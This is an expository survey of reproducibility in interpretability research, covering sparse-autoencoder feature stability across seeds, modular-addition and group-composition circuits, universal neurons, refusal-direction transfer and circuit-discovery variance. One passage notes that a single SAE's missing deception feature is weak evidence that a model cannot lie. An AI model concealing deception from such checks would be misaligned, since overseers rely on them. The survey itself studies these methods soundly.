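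Song and colleagues use a theorem about unique decompositions to explain why TopK SAEs could agree. Suppose two dictionaries both reproduce the data perfectly using at most $k$ of their $n$ directions at a time, and different sparse combinations never give the same sum. If the data contain a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, the dictionaries must be identical up to order and scale. For the toy problem, that is 940,800 examples, but the SAEs agreed when trained on 50,000. With 16,384 features and k = 64, the number has more than 360 digits. Real TopK SAEs also leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so they don't meet the theorem's condition of perfect reconstruction. The theorem shows that a large dictionary can in principle be unique, but it doesn't guarantee this for any SAE trained on a language model.

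### Which features reappear

It is hard to tell from nine seeds whether a particular feature is reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the internal state of GPT-2 after layer 7. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature found in 76 of those 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

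The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to the mean. Roughly half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and nearly a tenth were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer). Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random stable features from the SAE's sum, then did the same with four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features activate less often. Deleting the unstable features barely changed how well the sum matched GPT-2's internal state, while deleting the stable ones worsened the match much more. They found the same pattern when they put each altered sum back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next word.

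Judging by their automatic labels, unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable features more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. After seeing 100 examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 could sort features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

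### A rotated dictionary

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE describes the same part of the model's internal state. Take a state with three dimensions, and suppose one SAE has learned the coordinate axes, $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$. A second SAE has learned

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \quad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

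Each of these directions has length 1, and any two of them are perpendicular, so they span the same space as the axes. The state (3, 0, 0), for example, is $3e_1$ in one dictionary and $2u_1 - u_2 + 2u_3$ in the other. The cosine between a direction of length 1 and an axis is the direction's coordinate on that axis, so the highest cosine for any pair is 2/3, or about 0.67. The two SAEs therefore share no features at a threshold of 0.7 but would share all three at 0.65.

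The example also shows why an SAE's directions cannot usually be rotated freely. The second dictionary needs three entries for a state that the first describes with one, and it needs a negative coefficient, which SAEs do not normally allow. If most of the data lie along the axes, training should favour the axes. The choice of directions becomes arbitrary when no set gives a clearly sparser description, which can happen when many concepts share a few dimensions.

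Gerasimov and colleagues tested that case with artificial data built from 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Directions learned for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself.

GPT-2's unstable features show a milder version of this pattern. They fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. The main subspace of one seed's unstable features also approximated the subspaces from other seeds well. This is partly expected, because a subspace of 450 dimensions already contains more than half the squared length of an average random direction. More convincingly, a simple classifier trained to pick out one SAE's unstable features by their direction worked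 almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable features may have other causes.

### Why one paper finds 30% and another 75%

The two percentages measure the same kind of thing, since the mean reappearance rate equals the share of features that have a match in an average pair of SAEs. But the experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
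|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Place in the model | A feedforward layer | Internal state after layer 7 |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Best match |
| Must reach 0.7 | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| SAEs compared | 2 | 96 |
| Features matched | 30% | About 75% |

Dictionary size probably explains some of the gap, but its effect isn't consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share on GPT-2 fell only from 45% to 43%, but the unstable share at layer 7 of Pythia 160M rose from 6% to 47%. Larger models don't always show less agreement either. SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had a larger stable share than SAEs of the same size on the much smaller GPT-2.

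The closest comparison is on Pythia 160M, where both teams trained SAEs with 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds shared 42% of features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs at layer 7, 57% of features reappeared in nearly every run. Since the model and dictionary sizes were the same, the remaining differences that could explain the gap are the place in the model, the training settings and the stricter matching rule. Both teams found that longer training raised agreement and that allowing more active features lowered it. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap varied with the layer and with whether the SAE read a feedforward layer or the internal state. But neither team started from the other's set-up and changed one setting at a time, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

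Barez and colleagues write in their survey that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds. This is a fair warning, but it would be a mistake to treat any single percentage as a property of SAEs in general.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, merged near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed GPT-2's internal state about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its labels scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts.

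Pooling requires extra training runs, although a modest number was enough. The further training also made some of the chosen features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. A pool that favours features found by most seeds will tend to drop rare but meaningful ones, perhaps including the feature for Supreme Court citations.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to get stability from a single run. They require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of representative data points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. Brzozowski and Chung found that the reported stability came from somewhere else. Every run started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start and measured the distance between runs, which is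 1 minus the mean similarity of matched features:

| SAE on Pythia 160M | Distance between runs | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start beat the archetypal one on both measures. In a separate experiment with random starts, two archetypal SAEs were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while ordinary ones were within 0.17 of each other. The archetypal constraint may help elsewhere, since these results come from one layer of one language model and from images of rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings.

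Paulo and Belrose argue more generally that agreement at the end of training is evidence only if the runs started from different initializations. Shared initializations may have misled other researchers too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features across neighbouring layers.

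Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in how researchers apply cosine similarity. If a model's internal states all share a large average component, directions that stay near the data will look alike whatever they represent. Subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres for Pythia 160M from 0.36 to 0.002.

Ordered dictionaries give features different roles. In a method by Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025), which Gerasimov and colleagues summarize, the first few features must reconstruct the internal state as well as they can on their own, then a longer list must do the same, and so on. Swapping two features therefore changes the result. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work with several different numbers of active features. It cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% and raised the stable share from 52% to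 72%, while explained variance fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.876.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a method that takes less compute, which requires the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. The reason is clearest for an SAE with one feature and no offsets. If it reconstructs $x$ perfectly, then $x = (w_{enc} \cdot x)\, w_{dec}$. So $x$ is a multiple of $w_{dec}$, and substituting this into the equation gives $w_{enc} \cdot w_{dec} = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, the inner product is near 1 for many features but near 0 for a substantial group, and features in that group are less likely to turn up in a second SAE (the correlation is 0.65). Researchers with only one SAE could therefore use the inner product as a rough guide to which features to trust.

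TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with the constraint agreed better across seeds throughout training, and dead features almost disappeared. Reconstruction also improved, so the constraint has no obvious drawback so far. But Brzozowski and Chung tested it on only two models, both small by current standards.

### Going back to single neurons

Researchers can also avoid the SAE's seed by studying neurons directly instead of training an SAE. Early work turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several researchers questioned that belief in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons of its feedforward layers as with SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay arguing that most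 neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, as quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, reports that Cammarata calls the audit behind the 90% figure preliminary. It also reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The analyst chooses this definition, and a stricter one would presumably give a lower percentage.

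Studying neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features removes the autoencoder's training seed as a source of variation. A neuron's direction is part of the model, so two teams who study the same model will examine the same neurons. Rotation is not a problem either, because rotating the neurons would usually change the network's output. The teams' labels can still differ, since they depend on which passages the teams sample and who or what writes the descriptions.

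The network's own seed is still a possible source of variation. If Qwen3-32B were retrained with a different seed, its neurons might have different functions, and an audit of one trained model cannot show whether they would. The internal state that passes between layers, where Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs, also has no equivalent set of neurons, so researchers who study that state still need a tool to choose the directions.

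### A useful decomposition, or real units imperfectly recovered

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Their best evidence is that individual runs miss meaningful features and that agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew. If one true list existed, one might expect larger dictionaries to come closer to it. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation among several. On this view, SAEs should be judged by their usefulness, and simpler methods have sometimes outperformed them.

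Song and colleagues think the pessimism is premature. They regard inconsistency as a defect that better design can reduce, and they want researchers to measure consistency routinely. The strongest evidence for their view is the set of features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in nearly all of 96 SAEs. So many runs would be unlikely to produce the same directions if the choice were arbitrary.

However, reappearance alone can't prove that a feature is a unit of the model's own computation. SAEs with the same design share the same biases, so they could all divide the internal state in the same convenient but artificial way. ReLU SAEs share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs do, yet they explain less of the internal state, so it would be odd to infer from this overlap that their features are closer to the model's own computation. The share of stable features does collapse when the SAEs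 are trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, so stability reflects something that the model learned.

A feature that doesn't reappear with a different seed may still be real. In the artificial data with 20 directions in one plane, all 20 were real by construction, but different seeds produced different features for them. Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover the true directions by clustering what the SAE had left unexplained, but only because they knew how many to look for.

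The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which many stable features may well be real units, while unstable features are safer to treat as arbitrary descriptions of a region that matters only as a whole. A claim about such a region can hold even when the individual features change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations and found a mean similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs trained with different seeds. However, its measure of how localized the physical information was stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

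On either view, the absence of a deception feature from one SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception, because a single SAE can lack a meaningful feature that another seed finds. This matters for safety checks because some researchers hoped to use a full list of a model's features to verify that it never lies.

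## Networks retrained with different seeds

When researchers retrain an SAE, the model under study stays the same. Retraining the model itself is a harder test of a claim about a mechanism, because the mechanism may not form again. Under the universality hypothesis it should, since networks trained on similar tasks are expected to learn similar features and circuits. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where retraining takes little compute and researchers know the correct answer to every input.

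### Clock and pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number, and keeping the remainder, as on a clock, where ten plus three is one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 59. They described two algorithms, which both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the point $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$.

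The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the inputs:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

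The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 12 and 1, 6 and 7, and 10 and 3 each add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. To get the sum, the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$.

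Averaging fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give a weak signal. The pizza algorithm's score for $c$ has an extra factor that reflects this:

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 33%, and with three circles it was 91%.

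Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues defined a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the network's output for the correct answer depends less on the difference between $a$ and $b$. Their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their example clock network scored 0.85.

The pizza network had fixed, uniform attention, while the clock network had ordinary trainable attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with various mixtures of the two. The clock algorithm dominated above a certain share of trainable attention and the pizza algorithm below it, and this threshold rose as the networks got wider. Because attention and width changed from run to run along with the starting weights, these experiments are better evidence about the effects of design than about the effects of seeds. They also leave many networks unexplained, since only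 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves.

In 2025, a group at McGill University and elsewhere disputed that there were two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the neurons that come just after attention. Each of these neurons responds roughly as

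$$\cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2)$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ shift the two waves. If every neuron has equal shifts, then two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$, determine the response of all neurons with the same $w$. Those numbers are the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, doubled. If the shifts are unrelated, it takes four numbers. Neither case produces the clock's sum of angles.

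Across hundreds of training runs, the two shifts were nearly equal with both kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they examined, as the pizza account predicts. A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate instead of adding them, needed four dimensions, so the test could detect a difference.

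*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes all these networks as versions of one procedure. It resembles finding a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each condition leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. In the networks, the neurons for each value of $w$ narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and a few values of $w$ together single it out. The theory predicts that the number of values needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the paper's experiments confirmed this.

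The evidence from the neurons is strong, and "clock" now looks like the wrong name for what the standard networks do. But the two original examples still differ in how much their outputs depend on the gap between $a$ and $b$. A description as general as "narrow down the candidates" also fits more networks than one that specifies how each neuron does it. So whether retrained networks count as using the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

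### Three explanations of one set of networks

Modular addition is an example of group composition, the task of combining two elements of a mathematical group. A harder example uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues describe are both attempts to explain how small networks do this.

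Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks by means of representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

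$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When $c$ is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which maximizes this sum. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice that of the clock algorithm.

For five objects, the network can use any of six basic representations (besides a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything). The simplest, called sign, assigns 1 or −1 depending on whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores from these two representations explained 85% of the variation in the outputs, and removing the remaining 15% did not harm performance.

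Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on this task from different seeds, and also trained networks from four seeds for each of seven groups. All the networks they analysed appeared to use the same algorithm, but the seed affected which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned the 6 × 6 representation. They concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which the family of possible circuits is predictable but the circuits a given network learns depend partly on chance.

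Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six, and found that nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. Those values depended on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as "all those that move object 1 to place 5".

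Two neurons can test whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves an object from some place to place 5. If these two places are the same, object 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first input contributes the value of the place where object 1 lands, and the second contributes minus the value of the place that leads to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the places match. The network needs the second neuron, which has the signs reversed, because ReLU discards negative sums. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, the network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

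Stander and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss, a measure of error, fell further. Both results make sense if the network only needs to detect whether the sum is zero.

Stander and colleagues agreed with Chughtai and colleagues that neurons specialize in particular representations, but they found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of the sign representation. They also showed that a network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ produces outputs that correlate with the trace formula, so the pattern in the outputs was compatible with either coset counting or matrix multiplication.

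In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. It is easiest to picture with four objects placed at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement of the objects then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners, and the matrices of a representation describe these movements. For five objects, the equivalent shape has five corners in four dimensions.

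The part of a neuron that reads one input tracks where a certain corner goes, measured along a fixed direction. It has the form

$$f(x) = b^{\top} \rho(x)\, a$$

where $b$ is the corner and $a$ is the direction. This is a combination of the entries of one representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same value for all rearrangements that have the same effect on that corner, which explains the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form. Each team had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

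The new account also explains why 50 networks trained with different seeds favoured the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues, who trained them, had expected the choice between this representation and one other to be arbitrary, because both use 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable shape has five corners for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of corners, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

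To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized network's. If the idealized network scores the correct answer above every other answer by more than that difference, the real network is guaranteed to answer correctly. Trying every input would also establish the accuracy, but a program based on a good explanation should be faster.

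Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained from random starting weights. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. When they inspected these networks, they found that many were in fact different. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and in others the circuit lacked some pairs of corners. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, but this is weaker evidence against it because the calculation may have been too pessimistic.

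All 100 networks had the two properties the earlier teams reported, but only about half had the full mechanism. More detailed claims about these networks therefore depended more on the seed.

Training more networks did not settle the dispute. Both earlier teams had used dozens of seeds and found the same patterns, but both explanations predicted those patterns, so their recurrence could not show which explanation, if either, was correct. The experiments that altered the networks did not settle it either, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated them on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way.

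### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Working out a complete algorithm for a language model is much harder, so researchers usually ask whether individual parts recur across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different starting weights, and did the same for the larger GPT-2 medium. They ran the networks on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with it.

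With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues also found the best match among random mixtures of neurons, and subtracted that correlation from the real one. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four copies, was more than 0.5. By this standard, 1.2% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

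Universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some responded to a particular letter, some to medical text, and one to whether the previous token contained a comma. Others affected the output in a recognizable way, such as making the model less likely to predict a year. If a neuron had a close counterpart in one copy, it usually had one in all of them.

The networks may still have much in common despite the low percentages. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an especially strict kind of similarity, and they admit that there is no principled threshold. Two networks can represent the same information or use the same algorithm without matching neurons. For example, one network might use a single neuron for something that another spreads across several. The internal state can also be rotated between seeds, as McCann (2026) found in nine copies of Pythia-70m in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

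If Gurnee and colleagues' results hold for newer models, most neurons in Qwen3-32B, the model Cammarata audited, would have no close match in a retrained copy, even if the copy's neurons were just as understandable.

A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced universal neurons, those that recur across seeds, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common as training went on, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network during training) were still universal at later ones. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so at least some of what recurs across seeds contributes to those predictions.

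Researchers who study the effects of seeds mostly rely on public collections of retrained models. One is MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of BERT, but BERT fills in missing words rather than generating text as GPT-2 does. PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025, is more useful for studying the kind of language model common today. It includes nine seeds for each of several Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters, along with checkpoints from throughout training.

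In these models, Trott found that previous-word heads form at a consistent time but not in a consistent layer. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories and measured each head's average attention to the preceding token. In all four model sizes, strong previous-word heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models.

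In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns, so his results do not show that the heads have the same effect on each network's predictions. Previous-word heads are also an easy case, as he acknowledges, because they are simple and useful to any language model. More complicated circuits may well vary more.

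*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the development of a small language model and repeated the analysis for three more seeds. All four networks developed a similar overall structure, including a distinct region called the "spacing fin". In two of them, a group of tokens broke away from the main body while this region was developing. The study did not establish why this happened in only two.

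### One model or a whole class

Whether a researcher needs to retrain the network depends on the claim. "This deployed model refuses harmful requests by using this direction" is a claim about one network, so if the evidence is good, it does not matter whether another training run would produce the same direction. The researcher still has to check whether the result depends on the choice of prompts, the settings, or the seed of an SAE, and has to test the claim again when the company releases a new version of the model.

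One network is enough to show that transformers can solve modular addition with circles. The claim that transformers do solve it this way is about a class of networks. If it means all transformers, one counterexample refutes it, and supporting it takes a sample of networks that vary in whatever the claim generalizes over. Several seeds of GPT-2 small can support a claim about what its architecture and training data tend to produce, but they provide little evidence about models with a different design.

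A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty even if every network agrees. Suppose a mechanism is missing from a share $p$ of all possible training runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all have it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with perfect agreement:

| Networks that all have the mechanism | Share of runs that could still lack it |
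|---|---|
| 5 (GPT-2 small copies) | 45% |
| 9 (PolyPythias, one size) | 28% |
| 25 (MultiBERTs) | 11% |
| 50 (networks of Chughtai and colleagues) | 6% |

Nine seeds are therefore enough to show that a mechanism is common, but not that it is nearly inevitable.

An obvious objection is that the models people care about most have been trained with only one seed. Training a frontier model again just to change its seed would be extremely expensive, so nobody outside the companies can measure its seed variance, and the companies have little reason to. Trott accepts this and adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. He replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to answer. Researchers can use the seeds that are available, and he calls for more open models trained under controlled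 conditions.

Measurements of seed variance in much larger models are still missing, and results from models with up to 410 million parameters may not apply to models hundreds of times larger. Trott found that the timing of previous-word heads was more similar between larger models than between smaller ones, which is mildly encouraging, but the finding covers only one simple mechanism and a narrow range of sizes. Until there is better evidence, researchers who have studied one large model should limit their claims to that model.

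Trott also considers the objection that automated methods will make generalization unnecessary, because researchers will be able to analyse each new model from scratch. That would help with claims about deployed models, but he argues that researchers would still need a theory of which differences between models matter, if only to make sense of all the results.

Researchers can also compare existing large models. These differ in much more than their seeds, so agreement between them is stronger evidence for a general claim, but disagreement is harder to interpret. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding it to the internal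 state makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Armstrong and colleagues ran pairs of models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's internal states to the other's. They used the map to transfer the first model's refusal direction to the second, then compared its effect with that of the second model's own refusal direction. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised the average to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%, which may explain why some earlier attempts to transfer directions failed.

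This is good evidence for a claim such as "chat models tend to have a direction that controls refusal", but it does not show that the models compute the direction in the same way. The five seeds in the experiments changed the prompts and the control directions, not the training of the models, so they do not measure how much a refusal direction would change if a company trained the same model twice.

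## Circuit analyses repeated with other data and settings

An analyst can find a different circuit in the same trained network by drawing new prompts or choosing another defensible setting. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Méloux and colleagues warn that separate teams studying how the same model handles the same task could draw entirely different conclusions. How far this is true depends on whether a conclusion means the exact list of connections or the computation they carry out.

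### Why a discovered circuit is an estimate

Most automatic methods average each connection's patching scores over a sample of inputs and keep the connections whose average clears a cut-off. In their paper on circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues treat the average as an estimate of an unknown quantity, much as a poll estimates the views of a population. In a simple version,

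$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i), \qquad C = \{\,e : |\hat{\mu}_e| \ge \tau\,\}$$

where $S(e, x_i)$ is the patching score of connection $e$ on input $x_i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, $\tau$ is the cut-off and $C$ is the circuit.

Suppose two connections have true mean scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each score has a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 inputs, the two averages have standard errors of 0.010 and 0.009. If the scores are independent, the difference between the averages has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of

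$$\sqrt{0.010^2 + 0.009^2} \approx 0.0135$$

The weaker connection scores higher whenever this difference is negative, which happens in about 23% of samples. If the cut-off admits only one of the two, nearly one analyst in four will report the wrong one. With 1,000 inputs, the figure falls to about 1%. Real scores are computed from the same inputs and may rise and fall together, which would make swaps rarer. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level of detail these studies use, so many can have scores close to the cut-off.

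The spread in this example is realistic. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its mean. Exact patching is slow because each connection needs separate runs, so most researchers use a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the internal value. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Halving the standard deviations in the example above would cut the rate of swaps from 23% to 7%, so the shortcut can add a lot of instability.

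### Redrawn prompts

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. They tested IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a date range with a later year. With 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task, the mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, but the values varied widely.

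| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Inputs where the circuit's output differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
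| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

In four of the eight rows, the circuit disagrees with the full model on about two thirds of the inputs or more. These circuits are poor, and it is not very surprising that a method that fails to find a working circuit fails differently each time. But this can't be the whole explanation for the instability, because the greater-than circuits matched the model on 79% of inputs and were still among the least stable.

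Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 connections each exceed 0.8 only if they share at least 89. Only one of the eight rows meets the threshold. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and note that the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit that keeps its most important connections and swaps only minor ones could still fall short.

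Circuits were more stable across new prompts than across bootstrap resamples. The mean index was 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. This is surprising because new prompts should differ at least as much as resampled old ones. Méloux and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. Alternatively, the experiments may not be comparable. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets, which suggests that the data differed in more than which prompts were sampled.

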